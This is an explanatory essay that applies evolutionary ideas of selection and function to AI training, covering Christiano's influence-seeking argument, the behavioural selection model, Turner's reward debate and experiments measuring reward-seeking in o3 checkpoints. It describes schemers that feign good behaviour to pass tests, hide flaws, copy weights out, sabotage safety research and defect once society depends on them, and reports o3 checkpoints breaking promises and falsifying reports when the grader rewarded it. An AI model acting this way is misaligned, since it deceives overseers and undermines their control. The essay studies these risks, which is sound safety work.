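Okasha adds a condition, which he calls unity of purpose, for treating a whole organism as an agent, even in this "as if" sense. The organism's features must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, normally its fitness. Functions belong to single features, and the functions of different features in one organism may conflict.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome with genes that disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer working sperm, but all of the sperm that remain carry the X variant. The trait spread because it benefits that chromosome, although it doesn't benefit the fly. Most of the fly's other features, such as its mating behaviour, help it to reproduce, but the loss of Y-carrying sperm can't be explained by what the fly is trying to achieve.

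Okasha also discusses ants infected with a liver fluke. Every evening, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. During the day, the ant looks for food like any other ant, so its behaviour seems to serve two incompatible goals.

It is unclear how much unity an agent needs. Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that if a single feature with a different origin destroyed unity, hardly any organism would count as an agent. People have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. Wilson therefore treats unity as a matter of degree, which makes it harder to use as a test of agency. In a later paper, Okasha accepts minor departures from unity, but his examples still give good reason to examine features one by one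 before attributing a goal to the whole.

The condition also applies to things other than organisms. In an online group, some rules may last because they keep members together, while some kinds of post may spread because they start quarrels. Both have functions on the selected-effects account. But the group has no single purpose that explains both, and the posts may destroy the group if they spread far enough.

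### What selection produces, and whose goal it is

Selection directly produces features that helped their bearers last or spread under past conditions. It also shifts populations towards those features, and this shift may look like steering. This is the weak reading of step 6, and it holds wherever the conditions for selection are met.

Selection is less certain to produce mechanisms that correct errors, such as the one some bacteria use to swim towards water with more oxygen. These mechanisms help most when circumstances change too quickly for selection to keep up, but a suitable variant has to arise, and its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks. A headline can't evolve such a mechanism, however long selection continues, but a bot could if its code varied and some versions changed their wording whenever clicks fell.

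Represented goals and planning require additional mechanisms, so the strong reading of step 6 requires evidence about a particular system's internal workings. Even where such goals evolve, they may be for something other than persistence, because selection can favour pursuing anything that used to correlate with survival and reproduction, such as sweetness or a certain level of light.

People can also attribute a goal to the wrong thing. Three candidates are the process of selection, the variant that spreads, and the carrier, which holds the variant or passes it on. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks that treating evolved organisms as agents is often justified, but treating natural selection itself as one often leads to confusion. He finds no general theoretical reason to believe that selection maximises fitness. Selection is operating when price-cutting spreads through a population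 of companies until all of them earn less, but it is hard to name a goal that selection is achieving.

The variant is usually the right place to look for a function. When an infected ant climbs, the climbing has a function for the fluke, while the ant is the carrier and supplies the senses and muscles. Carriers may have goals of their own that help the variant spread. A person who retypes a chain letter wants to avoid bad luck, while the threat functions to get the letter copied. If people stop believing the threat, the letter doesn't adjust to restore their belief, and it dies out unless someone happens to type a version that still gets people to copy it.

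## The argument that training produces influence-seeking patterns

The threat in a chain letter has a function but no goal. The patterns that worry Paul Christiano do have goals. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, he discusses patterns that want to expand their own influence, with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples. He argues that AI training may find such patterns and strengthen them because they perform well, after which developers may be unable to get rid of them. His reasoning has five premises:

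1. Training tries out an enormous number of policies and refines the ones that score well.
2. Once policies understand the world well enough, some of them may seek influence.
3. Those policies will score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.
4. Many different goals would lead a policy to seek influence, while the goal that the developers intended is a narrow target.
5. Influence-seeking policies are hard to remove, because rewarding apparent good behaviour favours whatever is best at appearing good.

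Suppose a developer trains a model to keep a company's accounts. The model will do the work carefully if its goal is accuracy. It will also do so if its goal is to control the company's money in ten years' time, provided it has learned that developers discard models that do badly. The accounts would be good in both cases, so the developer couldn't use them to tell which goal the model has.

The argument assumes that training has already produced a policy with the goal (premise 2). It uses selection to explain why that policy would survive (premises 3 and 5), not how the goal arose. It therefore depends on the strong reading of step 6, in which individual products of selection pursue something.

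### When two policies score the same

Premise 3 is that influence-seekers score well, which is weaker than saying they score best. If the grader never makes a mistake, the honest accountant and the ambitious one get the same reward, so selection favours neither. The outcome then depends on which kind of policy the training process is more likely to find, so the argument rests mostly on premise 4.

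The fact that many goals lead to influence-seeking is weak evidence that training will produce one of them. Meaningless strings of letters vastly outnumber sentences, yet language models write sentences, because training doesn't pick its results evenly from everything possible. To conclude that training will probably produce an influence-seeking goal, we need to know which goals neural networks learn easily.

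Grading mistakes strengthen premise 3. Suppose the grader rewards neat but false accounts in 2 per cent of tasks. A model that gives honest accounts loses reward on those tasks, while a model that does whatever scores well does not. Selection then favours the second model, but it would equally favour a model that had only learned to make accounts neat.

One reason for reassurance, according to Christiano, is that training makes small changes to policies that already work. A model may therefore learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he adds that if the model's grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect once it is sophisticated enough for this, a slight increase in influence-seeking may raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would.

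He thought it very plausible that developers would encounter influence-seeking by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would get it almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid it. He had no experimental evidence for these judgements.

### Tests that select for appearances

Developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it, but *What failure looks like* warns that this may make seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes a similar mechanism as a ratchet. In its scenario, developers catch a model hiding flaws in its work and penalise it, and the model gets better at avoiding actions they could catch. Each round of punishment leaves misbehaviour that is more patient or harder to detect.

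A test can remove most influence-seeking models but leave a higher proportion of careful ones among those that remain. In an invented example, 100 candidate models include 80 straightforward ones, 18 clumsy influence-seekers and 2 careful ones. A test passes every straightforward model and rejects 90 per cent of the clumsy influence-seekers but only 10 per cent of the careful ones. On average, 80 straightforward models, 1.8 clumsy influence-seekers and 1.8 careful ones survive. The test has cut the share of influence-seekers from 20 per cent to about 4. But careful models have gone from a tenth of the influence-seekers to half of them, so a second round of the same test will help less.

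If there had been no straightforward candidates, the test would only have made the survivors harder to catch. So premise 5 is most worrying when good policies are rare or when developers train repeatedly against a single test. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems, and says they work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. If AI models are too sophisticated for people to check, other AI models will have to check them, and training those checkers could favour influence-seeking too.

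In his scenario, influence-seekers remain useful until society has become so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then they stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since the models would have to have such long-term aims and recognise when to stop cooperating.

Christiano applies the same argument to an economy of interacting systems. Building a system from separate parts, instead of training it as a whole, may help people understand and control it. But if influence-seeking patterns appear anyway, a complicated economy gives them more opportunities to gain influence.

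### A causal graph of selection

Christiano did not specify what competes inside a single model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats the competitors as cognitive patterns, meaning any computations in a model that affect its actions. In a cleaning robot, one such pattern might be "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions. Researchers could estimate it by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's actions change.

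A pattern is selected if its influence grows. Two patterns can compete in this sense within one set of weights, without either being copied. The model's main claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes increases that influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris work this out for a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second model that grades the work. Simplified, their causal graph looks like this:

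actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Deployment is the period when the model does useful work, inside or outside the company that made it. To predict how well a motivation will do, we find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would also bring influence in deployment. A model that aims only to pass correct tests does fairly well, but it loses reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model scores something else higher. A competent model that aims for as many paperclips as possible in the distant future can do better, because influence in deployment would help it make paperclips, which gives it a reason to earn all the reward it can.

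Some motivations aim at things that are not on this path. Suppose a model is motivated to raise the number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can only do so by passing tests, training will strengthen the motivation. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that the training program uses, it will do that instead, and training will not strengthen the motivation. How well the motivation fits the training therefore depends on what the model is able to do.

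### Reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures

The graph gives three kinds of motivation that could be as fit as possible.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that is a close cause of it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which wants a high reward on its current task. *Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026, adds other kinds, including models that care only about the reward that follows from a single action and "deployment influence-seekers", which want developers to deploy them whatever their reward. Christiano's "influence-seeking" is broader and includes schemers.

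The patterns that bring the most reward aren't always the ones training strengthens most. Many training programs cap how far one update can change the probability of an action, so a huge reward may strengthen a pattern no more than a fairly large one does. A reward-seeker would still take big risks for the huge reward, and could lose influence as a result.

Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as paperclips, and they perform well because doing so helps them get it. They may be less fit than they first appear. A schemer might try to copy its weights to an outside computer or deliberately do poor work on safety research, and either could get it caught. It might also mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity.

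The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. One drive might be to pass tests when writing code, even faulty tests, and another might be to please the reader in conversation. If developers use only a handful of grading methods, one drive for each may be enough to score well. Varied training favours general motives because they can guide the model in tasks for which it has no habit yet, and training then strengthens them across many tasks.

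An experiment called an honest test could help distinguish reward-seekers from schemers and from models that seek deployment. Developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A model that seeks deployment should refuse, as should most schemers. A model with a mixture of these motivations might do either. However, the model may not believe the offer, and a well-behaved model would also refuse.

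The motives developers intend are usually less fit than these three when the reward is flawed. Developers can address this by improving the grading or by changing the instructions to match what the grader rewards. For example, they can tell the model during training that exploiting faulty tests is acceptable in this exercise. The model can then get full reward while still following instructions.

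Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" very broadly. They count "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation, and they point out that any behaviour fits some collection of context-bound motivations. This lets them discuss habits and plans in the same terms, but it also means that calling a model an X-seeker doesn't show that X is represented inside it. The description becomes testable when it predicts what the model will do in a new situation where pursuing reward, deployment and long-term power would require different actions.

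### What else decides the outcome

Since several motivations can be equally fit, the behavioural selection model also needs what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These are all the reasons, other than the behaviour a motivation produces, why training might lead to one motivation instead of another. Mallen and Shlegeris compare combining selection with these priors to Bayesian inference, in which prior probabilities still affect the conclusion after the evidence is considered.

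The priors favour different motivations. Schemers could have an enormous variety of long-term goals, which favours scheming if the number of possible goals matters. A single general motive may take fewer weights to store than dozens of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. Habits are quicker to apply than plans, which favours mixtures. Models also begin reinforcement learning with tendencies learned from human text, which may include a good idea of what developers want. No one has measured the strength of these effects in large models, so this account narrows the possibilities but can't show which is most likely.

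Developers add another round of selection when they test models and decide whether to change the training or deploy the result. A reward-seeker may do well in training by exploiting every faulty test, then fail an inspection. Ideally, the models that pass have the intended motives, but they can also be schemers or models that want to be deployed, since both have a reason to pass. Redwood Research thinks competition makes the second outcome more likely. A company whose models keep failing inspections has to deploy one anyway, fall behind its rivals, or train harder against the warning signs and risk hiding them.

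The order of events may also matter. If developers catch a crude form of cheating early and penalise it, the model may stop trying anything similar and never discover a subtle form that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph would predict little if most motivations formed this way.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection acts on a population, whereas training adjusts a single network by gradient descent. This method calculates whether a small increase in each weight would improve the result, then changes all the weights slightly in the directions that help.

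In a very simple case, the two processes can still be compared exactly. Suppose a model can give only two answers, one of which earns d more reward than the other. It stores one number for each answer, and turns the numbers into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the total. If x is the probability of the better answer, the average effect of basic reinforcement learning, apart from a constant for the size of the steps, is

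dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²d

The replicator equation for the same two answers is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)d

The better answer gains under both rules, but when it is rare it gains far more slowly under the training rule, because the model has to produce it before the grader can reward it. If the better answer starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it takes 1.5 times as long to reach 50 per cent under the replicator equation and more than nine times as long under the training rule. If the model never produces the answer, the answer never gains. This fits Mallen and Shlegeris's observation that many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because the models never tried them.

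In real networks, answers share weights, so strengthening one answer also changes others that the grader never scored. A tendency can therefore spread to situations in which nobody has rewarded it. The equations for separate variants don't include this effect.

Gradient descent is also closely linked to artificial evolution. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analyses a procedure that makes several mutated copies of a network and keeps the best network found so far. When mutations are very small, the procedure behaves like gradient descent with random noise and a limit on step size, so it moves the weights in the same average direction as gradient descent does.

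With larger mutations, selection and gradient descent can differ sharply. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (2021) considers a network with two identical parts and a component that combines their outputs. Suppose that moving a setting in either part by 1 raises the score by 1, but that a difference between the two settings lowers the score by 100 times the square of the difference. A mutation that moves one setting by 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 1, so selection rejects it. Gradient descent moves both settings together, so moving each by 0.1 gains 0.2 with no penalty. A mutation of 0.001 gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so selection keeps it, which is consistent with Whitelam's result. Gradient descent may therefore still change a structure that protects itself against large random changes.

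Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that training also differs from evolution because it keeps what is learned. Animals learn a great deal, but most of it is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Training adjusts the same network that produces the behaviour. Developers also choose what the network encounters, which is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) compares training with breeding instead of evolution in the wild.

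We can reasonably say that training selects among patterns if we mean that patterns gain or lose influence because of the behaviour they cause. But conclusions that depend on copying, random mutation or rival organisms need a separate argument to apply to training.

### Does reward become the target?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people often confuse being selected for scoring well with wanting to score well. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. He thinks training usually doesn't produce reward optimisers, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those needn't be about reward.

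Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot succeeds by recognising rubbish and moving it, so each press strengthens those habits. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training hasn't taught it to care about button presses. It might even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of button-pressing and leave the robot less interested in rubbish.

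Turner also argues that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it. The differences Pope describes don't weaken this point much, because one counterexample is enough to show that the inference isn't valid in general. Selection for reward is also just as much selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to approach red things.

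Christiano replied that the things that accompany reward rarely match it perfectly. Unless developers take extraordinary care, training will sometimes reward something other than completing the task. A model that understands its situation and chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will then score higher than one that only tries to complete the task, which is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour it. He also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because much more goes on in human brains than learning from reward.

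Turner answered that a model influences its own training, because it learns only from what it tries. An agent rewarded for raspberries might avoid a more rewarding blueberry if it foresaw that eating the blueberry would change what it wanted. This is possible, but the agent must be able to predict the effects of its own training and must already care about raspberries enough to protect that preference.

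Language models have since weakened one part of Turner's case, the claim that an agent would form other values before it learned about reward. They are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so any existing thoughts about reward can be strengthened from the start. In 2025 Turner accepted this and said he considered reward optimisers more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one spontaneously.

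His objection does less to answer Christiano's wider worry. A robot that protects its interest in rubbish from further training is trying to keep its influence over its own future behaviour. Turner quotes Pope as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes it didn't endorse, which Pope calls power-seeking, not reward-seeking. If Turner is right that training creates a variety of values unrelated to reward, some might become a schemer's long-term aims. But most habits don't involve plans about the future, so this too would need evidence.

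### Would unused long-term reasoning fade?

A schemer tries to score well only as a means to another aim, so it has to keep track of that aim and be ready to act differently when a better opportunity comes. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might atrophy. If scoring well is always the best plan during training, reasoning about alternatives never affects what the model does, and a schemer could gradually lose its original aim and become a fitness-seeker.

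Unused reasoning may not fade during training, because gradient descent doesn't adjust a weight that has no effect on the result. The reasoning fades only if something else changes the weights that produce it. Some training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, and updates made for other purposes can also overwrite the reasoning. If a program shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step, 5,000 steps reduce it by only about 5 per cent. Overwriting might be much faster, but its speed depends on which other tasks use the same weights.

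A schemer may also spend time on each task working out again that cooperating serves its long-term aim. A training program that penalises long answers could therefore favour a model that skips this step and simply tries to score well. A schemer could save the time by making good performance a habit and reconsidering only when something unusual happens.

Redwood Research notes that the atrophy argument also applies to a model that wants to be deployed, because its readiness to give up reward for deployment may also go unused in training. Inspections before deployment might preserve that readiness, but they could also preserve a schemer's reasoning. So atrophy gives some reason to expect reward-seekers instead of schemers, but little reason to expect models that want deployment instead of schemers.

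### When models think about their goals

In the behavioural selection model, training and testing strengthen or weaken an AI's motivations. A sufficiently capable AI might also examine its own motives, notice conflicts between them and settle on new ones. In May 2026 Mallen wrote that the original account had left out this kind of reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. He also expected motives to change during deployment as AIs gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another.

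Reflection could make the earlier arguments less reassuring. Redwood Research thinks that if training produces a model that cares mostly about its current reward and very slightly about the distant future, the slight concern might eventually dominate. A long-term goal gives the model a reason to preserve that goal, whereas wanting reward now gives it no reason to care what it will want later. It is also unclear what "reward" would mean to a model that is no longer in training. But Redwood Research adds that short-term motives and moral inhibitions can also lead a model to resist changes to its values, so reflection need not favour the longest-term goal.

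## Selection of traits measured in reinforcement learning

Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during reinforcement learning. Researchers can then ask each checkpoint the same questions and see which habits have become more common. Several groups did this in 2026 and found good evidence that training spreads traits nobody set out to reward, and more mixed evidence that it makes models pursue reward.

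### Answers as a population

For the population that selection acts on in training, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take every possible pair of a prompt and an answer. A pair's share of the population is the probability that it comes up. Each update to the weights multiplies that probability by some factor ω, which works like relative fitness and averages 1 across the population. If s is the amount of some trait in an answer, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

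ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This is the Price equation again. The first term is selection and the second is transmission. For any trait a reader could judge from the text alone, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. Copying errors, which can stop a catchy headline from becoming dominant, don't arise here because a slightly different answer is a separate member of the population with its own probability.

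Suppose a fifth of a model's answers open with a compliment. One update multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.05 and the probability of every other answer by 0.9875. The covariance between opening with a compliment and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.05 − 0.2 = 0.01, so the share with compliments rises from 20 to 21 per cent. We can calculate this only after the update, when we know both multipliers. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

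In reinforcement learning, a trait can become more or less common although the reward doesn't explicitly target it. Some researchers call this trait hitchhiking. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev saw something similar when he bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, some foxes had floppy ears and spotted coats.

The first demonstration replaces the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Each answer has a hidden quality that determines its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The trait spread over 2,000 updates when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. The changes calculated from the equation matched the actual ones, which was guaranteed because the equation is an identity.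 But the table does show that a trait that earns nothing by itself can spread simply because it is correlated with quality.

### Deference to wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. Training rewarded correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the suggestion. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Every run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight answers to each question.

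To measure deference, the researchers gave the model 512 other questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to it. At the end of training, the hints had almost no effect in the runs without suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. But in one of the three runs at 50 per cent, and two of the three at each of 75 and 90 per cent, the model followed nearly every wrong hint. The Price estimate of the average change in deference was within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the hint decides the answer.

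With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so it makes sense that copying spread only when hints were more reliable than that. "Hitchhiking" is therefore a loose name for what happened, because copying a hint that is usually right helps to produce right answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, which requires a trait to cause the difference in reproduction, selection favoured the copying itself. A similar doubt applies to the paper's opening example, the long-tailed widowbird. Males whose tails an experimenter had lengthened mated more successfully, so the tail itself seems to contribute to that success.

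The models in the control group learned to do the arithmetic, which was a better strategy than copying, and got 99 per cent of the test questions right when no hint was present. Some of the other runs probably kept copying because this kind of training compares the answers to one question with each other. Once all eight answers copy the same hint, they earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the program has nothing to strengthen. A run that starts copying early may therefore rarely produce the worked-out answers that could have replaced copying.

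### Features inside a network

Some traits don't show in the text. To track such traits, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on some texts and not on others. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 features in its twelfth layer. Before training, five of these features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five were roughly neutral.

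Estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98. Because the equation is true by algebra, this mainly confirms that a sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. Less predictably, features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, while those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

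To simplify the problem, the researchers trained only the layers after the twelfth, so the features they measured couldn't change meaning. In an ordinary run every layer may change, so a feature that marked flattery might come to mark something else, and the transmission term would then no longer be zero.

### Where training departs from the replicator equation

The Price equation holds for any kind of update, because ω simply records what the update did. The replicator equation is more ambitious, since it calculates the next step from fitness, and training follows it only roughly. Most of these experiments used group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the training program gives each answer an advantage:

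advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the table of 512 prompts, each possible answer has a score that determines its probability. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the update rule changes an answer's score in proportion to the total advantage of its appearances in the group. An answer that doesn't appear keeps its score, however good it is, so rare answers gain more slowly than under the replicator equation.

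Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this. In a group of eight answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only correct one, 1 if four are correct, and about 0.38 if seven are correct. A correct answer's fitness therefore depends on how well the other answers in its group did.

Large training runs partly make up for the slow start of rare patterns by sampling many more attempts. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks to train its Beam model, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pattern that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times in such a run, even if it never became more common. It would probably not have appeared in a run of the hint experiment, which produced only 12,800 answers per run.

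### A model that graded itself

In all these cases the grader stays the same while the model changes. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), the grader changes too, because the model grades itself. Qwen3.5-2B answered questions, mostly about itself. After each answer, Zhong asked what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without providing any criteria, and the training program used that number. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong asked the model to grade its answer, and in the other half told it that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

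All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. One professed love for the universe, another sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. After training, some versions claimed to be Llama-3, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings, although quite a few of those had come to answer yes to any question.

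Since the starting point and the prompts were identical, the differences must have come from chance in the sampling of answers and ratings, which the loop then amplified. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a similar effect "rich-get-richer dynamics". A microphone howl settles near a pitch that the room and the equipment favour, but little outside this loop favoured one result over another. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and without matching runs under a fixed grader it can't show how much of the variety came from self-grading. The hint experiment shows that runs can also diverge under an external criterion if more than one strategy scores well.

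One of the 60 models began declaring that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". The sentence probably spread because it raised the rating that followed, just as the threat in a chain letter spreads by getting the letter copied. That gives the sentence a function on the selected-effects account. The habit doesn't show that the model understood how its training worked or wanted the sentence to survive, since a model without that understanding could fall into it too.

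### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

Soubki and colleagues' accounting can't tell us in advance whether a motive such as reward-seeking will take over. For that, someone has to assume how fitness changes as the model learns. *Physics of RL* (2026) tries out one set of assumptions. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about what will earn reward and those that don't. If a fraction p are of the first kind, then

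average reward = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where a is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and b is the average when it relies on habits it has learned for that task. *Physics of RL* calls a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill. If a is greater than b, there is a positive skill gap and training raises p. The post remarks that the resulting equations look something like replicator dynamics. The difference is that a and b change too, each improving faster the more the model uses it.

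Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of tests when it stops to think about what they check, and 30 per cent when it just writes code. Reward-seeking of this kind will spread at first, but it starts out rare, so the model meanwhile gets a lot of practice at ordinary coding. If ordinary coding becomes as successful before reward-seeking has spread much, reward-seeking will stay rare. Reward-seeking can also become common without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it much faster than at ordinary coding. The post calls this property learnability.

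Training on more tasks favours reward-seeking because learning on one task can transfer to another. A trick for formatting spreadsheets is useless in a chess puzzle, but the habit of asking what the grader will check may help with both. Each task where this habit earns reward strengthens it on every task, whereas local skills have to develop separately. Beyond a certain number of tasks, which the post calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking outgrows the local skills. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relation is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

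A rough calculation makes this plausible. Under the rule for two answers in basic reinforcement learning, a pattern that starts in 0.1 per cent of attempts needs more than nine times as much total reinforcement to reach half of attempts as one that starts in 1 per cent. If every task contributes equally and the local skills improve at the same pace, the rarer pattern needs about nine times as many tasks.

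*Physics of RL* simulated up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity, and the pattern held. But the simulations assumed that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. They also assumed that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't make a reward-seeker any better at it. The post acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but says correcting it would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore implies that training favours general strategies of every kind, including the reasoning skills developers want. It implies an advantage for reward-seeking in particular only where understanding the grader earns more reward than understanding the task.

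*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible outcomes of training that alternates between objectives: ecological generalists, conditional policies and strategy churn. Which one occurs depends on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same internal machinery. A model that can easily tell a coding test from a conversation might learn a separate policy for each and have little need for a general motive.

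Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising its symptoms. The team reports verifying the framework on several training pipelines and models. They also predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

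The verification and the prediction need different evidence. Price's decomposition correctly divides up the causes of a change that has already happened, but it doesn't show what a different mix of tasks would have produced. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would have to train some copies of a model on few tasks and others on many, using the same amount of computation for each, and compare how much the copies seek reward.

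### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

That comparison requires measuring reward-seeking, which is difficult because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model that its grader rewards something else doesn't work well, because some models recognise the statement as a test and choose whatever they think will make them look good.

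Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that mention, for example, that OpenAI's code grader prefers single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies write code differently, the direction of the difference shows whether they follow the grader or the leadership. The documents described only what each authority wants, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

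The opposing authority was necessary because when the documents in early trials described only one authority, models inferred that the others agreed with it. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, the team tested it on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the method look better at detecting reward-seeking than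 at ruling it out.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) in six pairs, on three matters of coding style and in both directions, which required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones against all three other authorities. Little changed in the pairs without the grader, which is the most persuasive part of the result. If later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents, the differences should have grown in every pair. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

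Quotation marks are a harmless trait, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty as the trait. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Some documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, while others reverse the two preferences.

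| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished raised the model's odds of breaking a promise about twofold at the early checkpoint and nearly 70-fold at the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

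The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to. It kept its promises once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on who wanted it.

In this respect the late checkpoint was closer to a fitness-seeker than the small arithmetic models, which kept copying hints after they had become useless. The evidence from o3's written reasoning is less consistent. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya in which explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same training run. But in their own tests designed to bring out such reasoning, it appeared in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts at both the early and late checkpoints.

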